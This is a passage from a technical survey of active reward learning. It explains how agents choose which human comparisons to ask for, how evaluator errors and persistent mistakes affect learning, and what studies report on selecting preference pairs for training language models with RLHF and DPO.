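If δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formulas reduce to the earlier model. If δ is 1, most owners asked about 4.9 and 5.1 would answer "about equal" 46% of the time, choose the better speed 31% of the time and choose the worse one 23% of the time. For a pair that differs by two points, raising δ from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of choosing the worse option from 12% to 5%, and 22% of answers become "about equal".

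In the simulations, the extra answer option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. It helped volume removal most, because a question with two identical options no longer achieves the maximum expected volume removed. With δ = 1, such a question scores 0.64, while the maximum for three answers is 0.67. Volume removal therefore still rates a useless question highly, and information gain still performed better in every task.

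The "about equal" option helped avoid mistakes, and the answers themselves were also informative because they count against every candidate that predicts a clear preference. For example, an owner who calls 2 and 8 metres per second "about equal" probably wants a speed near 5. When the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, the robot learned more slowly in three of the four tasks and about as fast in the fourth. The option also helped when each simulated user had a different δ and the robot had to learn it along with the reward function.

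The user studies left out the option to declare a tie, and other research suggests that people use it very unevenly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group's overall ranking. Some of them may have declared ties to avoid distinctions they could have made with more effort. If so, a robot that assumed the same δ for everyone would wrongly interpret those ties as a lack of preference.

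### What makes a comparison hard

Recent studies of people who judge text support the idea that small differences cause errors. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examined expert judgements of systems that write long answers to questions. The experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and agreement was substantially higher when the comparison included only one strong, one middling and one weak system.

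The way people read can also show that a question is hard. According to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. Rereading in general was associated with more agreement, so taking extra time isn't in itself a sign of a hard question. An agent that could observe people switching between responses might give less weight to the answers they then gave.

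But answers depend on more than the gap in quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs made to different standards and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time, 16.9 percentage points above chance. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of that advantage was associated with length. If so, people might do much worse on a pair with the same gap in quality but equal lengths, which a model based on quality alone would not predict.

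People may also overlook the feature that the agent is asking about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a remedy with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Before some sets of questions, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked participants to focus on it. Participants answered ten questions for each of two features under each set of conditions, and the robot always chose its questions by information gain.

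Naming the feature significantly improved the reward function the robot had learned after ten questions. Participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. Being told where to look should not have made the questions easier if people already weighed every feature in full, as the choice model for questions without an explanation assumes. In Merker and colleagues' alternative model, each feature has its own β, which is zero if the person ignores that feature.

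Directing people's attention to one feature has drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. In the simulations, when only one feature was in doubt, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to trade it off against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested how to do so.

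### When the model of human error is wrong

Information gain accounts for hard questions by subtracting the evaluator's uncertainty, but the agent can't observe that uncertainty and has to calculate it from a model of how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their method. Their simulations couldn't reveal the weakness because the simulated users made mistakes in just the way the robot's model predicted.

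Suppose the robot can ask one of two questions. The first splits the candidates evenly, and the robot assumes a 10% error rate, so it expects the answer to provide 0.53 bits of information. The second splits them 80/20 with a 5% error rate, which gives 0.49 bits. The robot asks the first. If people actually get that question wrong 30% of the time, the answer provides only 0.12 bits, and the robot should have asked the second.

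Setting the error rate too low would also make the robot trust the answer too much. It would multiply the odds in favour of the candidates that agree with the answer by nine, when the evidence justifies a factor of only 2.3. If the answer was wrong, the robot would then choose its next questions to suit the wrong candidates.

Estimating β for each person would correct part of this error. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, do this for assistive devices, whose users compare how two control settings affect them. Their program learns how sharply a user chooses while it learns what the user wants. A setting's effect on a particular person is uncertain until that person tries it, so a pair that looks easy and informative in advance may turn out to be neither. Park and Collins therefore choose settings that also improve the program's predictions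 of these effects. In simulations, this took fewer trials than choosing settings by information gain alone.

A model with a single β still represents all hard questions the same way, as a small gap in reward, even though they can be hard for different reasons. An owner may be unable to see any difference between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, in which case a wider gap in speed would help. The same owner may see clearly that one route is quicker and another spills less, and still be unable to decide between them. The robot might then do better to ask about time and spills separately, or to accept that the owner has no firm preference.

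Making questions easy can also give people the wrong impression. Bıyık and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that questions chosen by information gain may lead people to think the robot hasn't understood things it has already learned. An owner who believes this might answer to correct the robot instead of choosing the better option, and the choice model doesn't account for that.

The advantage of choosing questions can disappear when real people answer them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly tests its methods on artificial answers that always favour the option with the higher reward. It also tests them on crowd-sourced human comparisons from a dataset by Yuan and colleagues (2023). In that test, none of the methods learned the rewards well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Because the answers came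 from many people, differences in what those people wanted may explain the result just as well as the difficulty of the questions.

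## Consistent mistakes and a right policy missing from the candidates

Repetition and reweighting correct random mistakes because the owner has a fresh chance of being right each time the robot asks. A *persistent error* is a wrong answer that stays the same however often the robot repeats the question.

Suppose the owner's true limit is 11, but the plates start to rattle at speed 7 and the owner mistakes the rattle for damage. They refuse every speed above 6, so their answers are wrong for speeds 7 to 11. With strict elimination, the robot tries speeds 9, 5, 7 and 6 and settles on limit 6. If it asks each question three times, it gets twelve consistent answers and still settles on limit 6.

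Reweighting does no better. The table shows Nowak's update with β = 0.2, starting from sixteen equally likely limits:

| Trip | Speed tried | Owner's answer | Weight of limit 6 | Weight of limit 11 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 9 | not acceptable (wrong) | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 6 | acceptable | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 8 | not acceptable (wrong) | 25% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7 | not acceptable (wrong) | 37% | 0.6% |
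| 5 | 6 | acceptable | 57% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 7 | not acceptable (wrong) | 70% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 6 | acceptable | 84% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 7 | not acceptable (wrong) | 90% | 0.1% |

Each refusal at speed 7 makes limit 6 four times as likely relative to limit 11, and no later answer reverses this. The owner is wrong about only five of the seventeen speeds (29%), but Nowak's condition applies to each question separately, and the error rate at speed 7 is 100%. The search also repeatedly tests the speeds the owner misjudges, so five of the eight answers it receives are wrong.

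A better reweighting rule would not help, because an owner whose true limit was 6 would give the same answers. The robot needs another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the plates or a second person's opinion.

### Why people repeat the same mistake

People often judge an action against what they have come to expect from the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each worker first learned whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and its first two walks matched that description. On the third walk, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. They gave the first step of that walk an average of 9.8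 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

Individual ratings varied widely, but the average rating for the same action changed sign. Strict elimination would treat the praise as proof and delete the policy that took the shortest route.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, or how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The second has an advantage of about 1 for an agent that nearly always takes the first, and about −1 for an agent that nearly always takes the third. COACH makes praised actions more likely without ruling out the others, which avoids deleting the right policy. But it loses the speed of elimination and guarantees only a policy that no small change would improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop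 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

An action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so a satisfied trainer may simply stop responding. Other trainers stay silent when they disapprove. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions in which people taught a virtual agent a simple behaviour:

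| Usual response to a right action | Usual response to a wrong action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| reward | silence | 125 |
| reward | punishment | 93 |
| silence | punishment | 6 |
| silence | silence | 3 |

An agent that took silence as approval would have misread the trainer's habit in 125 sessions, while one that took it as disapproval would have done so in only six. To interpret silence, Loftin and colleagues use the probability ε that the trainer misjudges an action, and the probabilities μ₊ and μ₋ that they stay silent after an action they consider right or wrong:

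P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mainly gives rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, stays silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by 4.6. An agent that assumed the opposite habit would shift the odds by the same factor in the wrong direction, so longer training would make it more confident in its mistake. Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL algorithm infers the trainer's habit during training instead of assuming one.

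Evaluators can also give wrong answers because they see only part of what happened. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a real robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds using image data the trainer couldn't see. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and a robot this fast makes 6 to 24 more decisions in that time. Metz and colleagues treat what the interface shows the person as one of the conditions that shape feedback.

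Suppose the owner waits in the dining room and sees only the top plate of each stack. If speeds 12 to 14 chip only the bottom plate, the owner will accept them, and the robot will settle on limit 14 as confidently as it settled on limit 6. Mishearing the rattle only made the robot too slow, but this mistake lets it damage plates on every trip. The owner's answers also favour policies that cause damage out of sight over policies that cause the same damage in view.

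An agent that drops an action after one "bad" label can make even a random mistake permanent, because the trainer never gets a chance to correct the label.

Evaluators who are each consistent may still contradict one another. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, cite three language-model projects that treated all feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ignoring such differences can bias the learned reward and produce policies that don't suit the people they are meant for.

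If two owners have limits of 6 and 11, and the robot asks whichever one is at home, speeds 7 to 11 may get a yes about half the time. If the robot doesn't record who answered, the answers for those speeds will look like one owner answering at random, and chance will decide which limit from 6 to 11 it favours. There may be no single right limit. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist when people's judgements are subjective and inconsistent.

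### When no candidate matches the answers

The owner who misheard the rattle gave answers that matched limit 6 perfectly. Consistent mistakes can also produce answers that match no limit on the list. Suppose the true limit is again 11, and the owner judges every speed correctly except 9, where a squeaking floorboard always makes them say no. They accept speeds 1 to 8, 10 and 11 and refuse the rest, so no single limit fits their answers.

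With β = 0.2, the robot tries speeds 9, 6, 8, 9, 8 and 9, after which limit 8 has 75% of the weight. From then on it alternates between speeds 8 and 9 and becomes ever more certain:

| Candidate | Wrong about speeds 8 and 9 | Wrong about all seventeen speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 17 (speeds 10 and 11) |
| Limit 11 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 17 (speed 9) |

The robot picks the worse candidate because it judges both on the two speeds it keeps trying. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) explains why this problem doesn't arise when one candidate is perfect and the answers are reliable. One answer that contradicts a candidate is then enough to rule it out, however the learner chose the question. Without a perfect candidate, the one that does worst on the contested questions may be the best in ordinary situations. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer,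 Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) points out that some early methods, including the selective sampling of Cohn and colleagues, may never find the best candidate in such cases, even with unlimited answers.

Learning is *agnostic* when the learner doesn't assume that any candidate is right. A candidate's error rate is how often it disagrees with the evaluator on situations drawn from their usual distribution. If the best candidate has an error rate of η, the learner tries to find one whose error rate is at most η + ε.

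"Best" here means only that a policy agrees most with the evaluator's answers. For the owner who misheard the rattle, limit 6 has an error rate of zero, so even a perfect agnostic method would choose it. These methods can correct for a poor sample of questions, but they can't detect that the evaluator's answers differ from what the evaluator wants.

### How many answers the best candidate takes

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that random errors with a limited rate add little difficulty, but that the lack of a perfect candidate can remove most of the advantage of choosing questions. For any η greater than ε, there are cases in which every learner needs on the order of

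η² / ε²

answers to have a better than even chance of reaching an error rate of η + ε. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this to *d*η²/ε², where *d* is the VC dimension of the list.

To see where the square comes from, suppose the owner's tolerance depends on whether guests are within earshot, which none of the candidate policies takes into account. The candidates disagree on a fifth of trips, and the owner accepts 55% of those. A policy that always accepts them is wrong on 9% of all trips, and one that always refuses them is wrong on 11%. The robot has to find out whether the owner accepts more or less than half of the disputed trips, which takes about 270 answers for 95% confidence. If the acceptance rate were 52.5%, it would take about four times as many. Choosing among these trips doesn't help, because each candidate gives the same answer for all of them.

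For straight boundaries on a chart, *d* is 3. With η = 10%, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 300 answers for ε = 1% and 30,000 for ε = 0.1%. If a perfect speed limit existed and answers were reliable, the same tenfold gain in precision would take only three or four more questions.

Choosing questions can still greatly reduce the number of answers a learner needs. A learner that asks about random situations needs on the order of *d*η/ε² answers, and the lower bound does not rule out reducing this by a factor of about 1/η, or ten when η is 10%. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that an algorithm can achieve this kind of reduction for every list of candidates. Earlier general methods guaranteed an improvement only for some lists.

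Allowing the agent to abstain can exponentially reduce the number of answers it needs. The learner in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) achieves this by declining to predict when the evaluator's answers are close to random. It also stops asking about cases that are nearly impossible to settle. An agent that abstains still has to act, so it needs a safe default, such as carrying the plates slowly.

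The lower bounds may be too high when errors are persistent, because the agent can remember a fixed answer instead of estimating an acceptance rate. In the floorboard example, seventeen trips, one at each speed, would show exactly how often each limit conflicts with the owner's answers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) suggests that choosing questions may help significantly when every situation has a fixed answer, but leaves the general case to future work.

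### Asking at random where the candidates disagree

Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), was the first to tolerate any kind of error while keeping some of the advantage of chosen questions. It assumes only that situations come independently from a fixed distribution. It works as follows:

1. Find the *region of disagreement*, which contains every situation about which at least two remaining candidates disagree.
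2. Draw situations at random from that region and ask the evaluator about them.
3. Use the answers to calculate a lower and an upper limit on each candidate's error rate in the region.
4. Remove a candidate only if its lower limit is above some other candidate's upper limit.
5. When the region has shrunk by at least half, start again with the smaller region.
6. Stop when the error that could still be at stake is no more than ε.

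A² skips situations where all the remaining candidates agree, since those can't affect which one is best. Where they disagree, it samples situations as they ordinarily arise instead of choosing those that split the candidates most evenly, so the sample doesn't favour the wrong candidate.

If the robot in the floorboard example has narrowed its list to limits 8 to 12, the region contains speeds 9 to 12. Limit 11 is wrong about one of these four speeds and limit 8 about two. The robot has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 50%, which takes far fewer trips than telling 6% from 12% across all seventeen speeds. Because A² never measures the errors that all the candidates share, it can sometimes find a nearly best candidate with fewer answers than it would need to estimate that candidate's error rate.

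The saving depends on how fast the region where candidates disagree shrinks as bad candidates drop out. The *disagreement coefficient* θ, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this. If each candidate in a group differs from the best one in at most a fraction *r* of situations, then the situations where any of them differs from it make up at most a fraction θ*r* of the total, and θ is the smallest number for which this is true at every *r*.

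For speed limits spread evenly along a line, θ is at most 2, because the limits within *r* of the best one lie in a band that extends *r* on either side. The dishwasher example is much worse, with a θ of 8, because any two of its sixteen policies differ on only two dishes, an eighth of the total, but together the policies disagree about every dish. With 1,000 dishes, θ would be 500. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) calls a problem easy if good candidates disagree on only a small fraction of examples.

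If θ stays bounded, a later method of this type needs on the order of η*T* + *d* log² *T* answers for *T* situations. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the first term is unavoidable. When η is close to zero, the second term dominates, and the number of answers grows about as slowly as in binary search. For speed limits, A² likewise keeps its exponential advantage only if η is small enough compared with ε.

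Even splits can still help under a similar condition. If ε is at least some fixed multiple of η, the method in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) needs at most about log *N* times as many answers as the best possible strategy.

Beygelzimer and colleagues noted in 2009 that agnostic methods with such guarantees had not yet been used in practice. They usually had to examine every candidate, and relied on cautious error limits that could make them ask for many more answers than necessary.

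### Safeguards and their costs

Nowak's safeguard uses ordinary search but checks the result. The agent divides its budget of *n* questions into three equal parts:

- It uses one part to search by even splits with reweighting, which gives a candidate *h*₁.
- It spends another on situations drawn at random and picks the candidate with the fewest errors on them, *h*₂.
- It draws the last part at random from the situations where *h*₁ and *h*₂ disagree, and keeps whichever makes fewer errors.

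In the floorboard example, the search gives limit 8, and enough random trips will give limit 11. These limits differ at speeds 9, 10 and 11. The owner's answers support limit 11 at two of those speeds and limit 8 at one, so using the last part of the budget to compare the limits there will usually correct the mistake. For the owner who misheard the rattle, both methods give limit 6, so there is nothing to compare.

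The expected error rate is at most that of the better of the two candidates plus √(3/*n*). This extra term is 10 percentage points for 300 questions and 1 point for 30,000, so the guarantee is weak for an agent that can ask only a few dozen. When the check turns out to be unnecessary, the agent still needs more questions, because only a third of them go to the search. For 1,024 speed limits with 10% random errors, Nowak's formula guarantees 99% success after about 370 answers with the check, compared with about 120 without it.

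A simpler precaution is to reserve some questions for random situations throughout the search. If the robot has settled on limit 8, a random trip has a 2 in 17 chance of being at speed 10 or 11, where the owner's yes would contradict that limit. Ten random trips have a 71% chance of including at least one at these speeds, and twenty have a 92% chance. The robot learns nothing new from most of the others. A single contradiction could be a random mistake, so the robot should repeat the trip before drawing a conclusion.

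*Importance weighting* combines random and chosen questions. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' method, an agent that asks about a situation with probability *p* counts the answer 1/*p* times. An answer with a one-in-ten chance of being requested counts ten times, which makes up for similar situations that the agent skipped. If *p* never falls below some minimum *m*, the agent will eventually find the best candidate. But a low minimum makes the estimates unreliable, and under the guarantee the agent may need up to 2/*m*² times as many answers as it would with random questions. That is 8 times as many when *m* is one half and 200 times as many when *m* is one tenth.

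Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore prefer to set *p* according to how much the remaining candidates' predictions differ. With this rule, the method is never much worse than learning from random questions, and it needs no fixed minimum. In their experiments, importance weighting substantially reduced the number of labels without making predictions less accurate.

### Choosing whom to ask

None of these safeguards can detect an error that affects all of one person's answers. To detect such an error, the agent needs another source, and it may have several to choose from. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes an agent that picks the teacher whose next answer should be most informative. Freedman and colleagues extended this idea in work first released in 2023 and revised by 2026. At each step, their agent either acts, without seeing how much its action was worth, or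 pays one of several teachers to compare two outcomes. It plans several steps ahead to decide whom to ask and when.

In a simulated test, the agent recommended conferences to a student after consulting three professors. One answered at random, one was barely better than random, and one was almost always right. Over 1,000 steps, the agent earned more than agents that stopped learning after 50, 100 or 200 steps, though the comparison was somewhat unfair because those agents had to rely on the professor who was barely better than random. When the agent could decide when to ask but got a professor at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

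A less accurate teacher can be more useful than a nearly perfect one. Suppose the agent needs to know whether one outcome is better than another by one point or by three. A nearly perfect teacher will choose the better outcome almost every time in both cases. Under the usual choice model with β = 1, a less careful teacher will choose it 73% of the time if the gap is one point and 95% if it is three, so the agent can infer the gap from how often the teacher makes mistakes.

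Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, with COVID-19 tests in place of teachers. The tests ranged from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. The agent identified the best vaccine using few tests. An agent that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never found out which vaccine was best.

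This method is limited in handling persistent errors because it assumes that all teachers want the same thing and describes each teacher's reliability with a single number. Freedman and colleagues estimate that number from how often a teacher picks the better of two known options. If the robot tested the owner who misheard the rattle by asking about speeds 4 and 17, it would rate the owner as highly reliable and ask them more often. Liu and colleagues point out that the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. They describe newer methods that let reliability vary and choose the question and the annotator together. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased reliability estimates can exclude people if the agent stops consulting those whose views differ from the majority's.

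A second household member who isn't misled by the rattle would accept speed 9, and the disagreement would alert the robot to a problem. The robot would still need to check the plates for damage to find out who was right. If both people thought the rattle meant damage, they would agree on limit 6, and asking the second person would only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

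## Results from training language models on chosen comparisons

A language model is also a policy, where the situation is a prompt, such as a user's question, and the action is a complete written response. An evaluator who compares two responses to the same prompt gives a binary answer, and developers often use tens of thousands of these answers to train a model that has already learned to write. Nobody can list the candidate policies for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use a small group of trained models to estimate how a comparison would split the candidates. Choosing comparisons this way made most of the labels unnecessary in some studies but did not reduce the number needed in others.

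### How comparisons train a language model

The program first needs a reward model, which in this setting is usually a language model altered to produce a score instead of text. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the evaluator prefers the first. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty

−Σ ln P(the evaluator's answer)

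Suppose the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, which gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. If the evaluator prefers the first, the penalty is 0.31, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the evaluator prefers the second, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores closer together, about 2.7 times as hard.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began, so training on a comparison directly makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. DPO therefore trains on the compared responses themselves,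 whereas RLHF can use the reward model to train on any number of responses that nobody has compared.

### An ensemble in place of a list of candidates

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on the same task with different random starting values or different samples of the data. Each member of an ensemble of reward models is a reward function that roughly fits the answers so far, so the ensemble is a small sample of the candidates, like the committee in query by committee.

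If every member made a definite prediction and a fraction *p* of them favoured the first response, the variance of the predictions would be *p*(1 − *p*). That is half of Dasgupta's measure, and it is highest for an even split. In practice, the members give probabilities, and the variance of those probabilities also takes account of how hard the question is:

| Members' predictions that the first response wins | Variance | Information gain |
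|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| All say 95% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Nine in ten say 90%, one in ten says 10% | 0.06 | 0.21 bits |
| Half say 90%, half say 10% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

Two identical responses would fall in the first row, so choosing by variance avoids the flaw in volume removal.

Training a hundred separate language models would take too much computation, so the members of an ensemble usually share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its end. An *epistemic neural network* has an extra input, the *epistemic index*, which selects one of the plausible reward functions. In one version, each index value selects a small trainable network and another with fixed random values, and adds their outputs. Training cancels out the random part where there are answers to learn from, but the members still disagree elsewhere, as they should.

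An ensemble can guide the choice of questions, but without the guarantees of a halving search. After each batch of answers, the program adjusts all the members instead of deleting the ones that were wrong. The members may also share a mistake, and then they will disagree little on the questions whose answers would help most.

### Mixed results from disagreement alone

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. They drew many pairs from the agent's latest behaviour and asked about those on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. When they compared this selection rule with choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, the rule made the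 agent worse in some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate each question's value of information.

The same tests showed that the timing of the comparisons matters. Agents sometimes behaved strangely when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In the tennis-like game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

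Early attempts to choose comparisons by information gain for language models also did no better than random choice. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to redundancy. A program normally picks a large batch of pairs before it retrains, and the pairs with the highest scores tend to resemble one another, so a few answers would have settled most of them.

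Melo and colleagues worked with about 93,000 comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. There were only about 14,000 different posts. When the program selected for information gain, about 30% of the posts in a typical batch were repeats. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for variety:

score = information gain + β × entropy of the prompts chosen so far

The entropy is high when the prompts are spread widely in the language model's internal representation, and the program updates the entropy after each pick within a batch. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict people's answers equally well on other Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text it hadn't trained on. Choosing by information gain alone still gave no benefit on the Reddit posts, but it helped on the news articles. The reduction in labels on Reddit was about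 the same for base models with 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

These savings were measured using real people's answers, so they are more convincing than results from a simulated evaluator. But Melo and colleagues tested only the reward model's predictions and left using it to train a language model for future work.

### A tenfold saving and its two causes

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their simulated evaluator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They compared four methods:

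| Method | Who writes the responses | When the model learns | How the program picks a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | once, after all the answers | at random |
| Periodic | the latest model | from scratch, after every 25,600 answers | at random |
| Online | the latest model | after every 64 answers | at random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | the latest model | after every 64 answers | the two of 16 responses with the most disagreement |

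The last method measures disagreement as the variance across an ensemble of 100 members. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Despite its name, the method doesn't weigh information against expected loss, as information-directed sampling does. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral," and only a choice between these two would show what the evaluator thought of the comment.

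Information-directed exploration matched the performance of offline training with 200,000 answers while using fewer than 20,000. Two changes contributed to this reduction. The program updated the model throughout training, so the evaluator compared responses like those the model was currently writing, and the program also chose which of those responses to compare. The online method makes only the first change and also did much better than offline training, so choosing the pairs must account for only part of the tenfold reduction.

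Asghari and colleagues plot the results of all four methods but give a ratio only for the combined effect of training online and choosing the pairs. The two effects multiply to give that ratio. For example, if online training with random pairs had needed 50,000 answers, training online would account for a factor of 4 and choosing the pairs for a further factor of 2.5.

Online training also needed a repair before it worked well. In earlier versions, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. For each response, the program changes the model in proportion to

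*p* − 1/2 + ε

where *p* is the reward model's probability that the response beats the one paired with it. Without ε, a response with a 40% chance of winning becomes less likely by as much as its rival becomes more likely. The small positive number ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", tips the balance slightly towards what the model already writes, and it prevented the collapse. Offline training isn't a demanding baseline for this improved version, and the comparison with the online method says more about the value of choosing.

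The projected 1,000-fold saving is much less certain. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate, which is how often the evaluator prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. With *n* answers, the curve is

*w*(*n*) = 1 − 0.5(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending both curves suggests that a million answers with information-directed exploration would do as much as a billion with offline training. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so this extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data. Small errors in *b* would change the ratio greatly.

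### Disputed pairs and pairs with a clear winner

A comparison that gives the program a lot of information about the evaluator may still be a poor training example for the language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing nine ways of picking pairs of responses. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote responses. An ensemble estimated each response's score and how uncertain that score was, and the program picked two responses. Another large language model, in place of a person, then rated each of the two from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions.

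The researchers used each resulting dataset of about 60,000 pairs in two ways. They fine-tuned a language model with DPO and tested it on school mathematics, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, and general requests. They also trained a separate reward model and tested how well it recognised better responses. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points:

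| Method | Pair it picks | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | the most uncertain winner | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | a response that looks safely good and its strongest rival | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two responses that are each plausibly the best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | the best of four random responses and one of the others | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
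| Random | any two | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| MaxMin | the best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest gap in quality that is still plausible | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | one plausibly the best, one plausibly the worst | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaQwen | a large Qwen model's response and a tiny one's | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The original UltraFeedback dataset, with the pairs its creators had chosen, gave improvements of 3.7 and 29.5 points.

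InfoMax comes closest to splitting the candidates evenly, because it picks the pair whose winner the ensemble is least sure about. It did worse than random choice for fine-tuning but 1.9 points better for the reward model, just short of the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, which pick pairs with a large predicted gap, did much better in fine-tuning and somewhat better for the reward model. Much of their fine-tuning gain comes from the test on general requests. Without that test, the average improvement is still 8.3 points for double reversed Thompson sampling and 6.7 for DeltaUCB, compared with 3.6 for random pairs and 1.6 for InfoMax.

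Melikidze and colleagues explain that two answers far apart in quality give a clearer training signal than two similar ones. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB were good at finding strong responses, but they often paired two strong ones, so there was little to learn from the difference. The other methods may have done worse partly because of DPO. With two alternative fine-tuning methods, IPO and SimPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did remarkably well, but only with large datasets.

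Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two large-gap methods were better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by UltraFeedback's rule, or by the methods that select for uncertainty or strong responses. The claim that the large-gap methods need one sixth of the labels is based on this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

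DeltaQwen weakens the case for choosing comparisons carefully in fine-tuning, because it got the best average without any judging. It always labels the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. However, reward models trained on its data were poor, and the data did much less well with IPO and SimPO. The saving from careful choice also leaves out the cost of generating 30 responses to every prompt, so it is worthwhile only if judging costs more than generating.

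### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing comparisons. They trained four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, to be harmless, to be helpful, or to follow instructions. In every run, the model learned by DPO from comparisons of its own latest responses. The only difference was whether the program picked the pairs at random or by a two-step rule. The rule first took the prompts whose responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in score.

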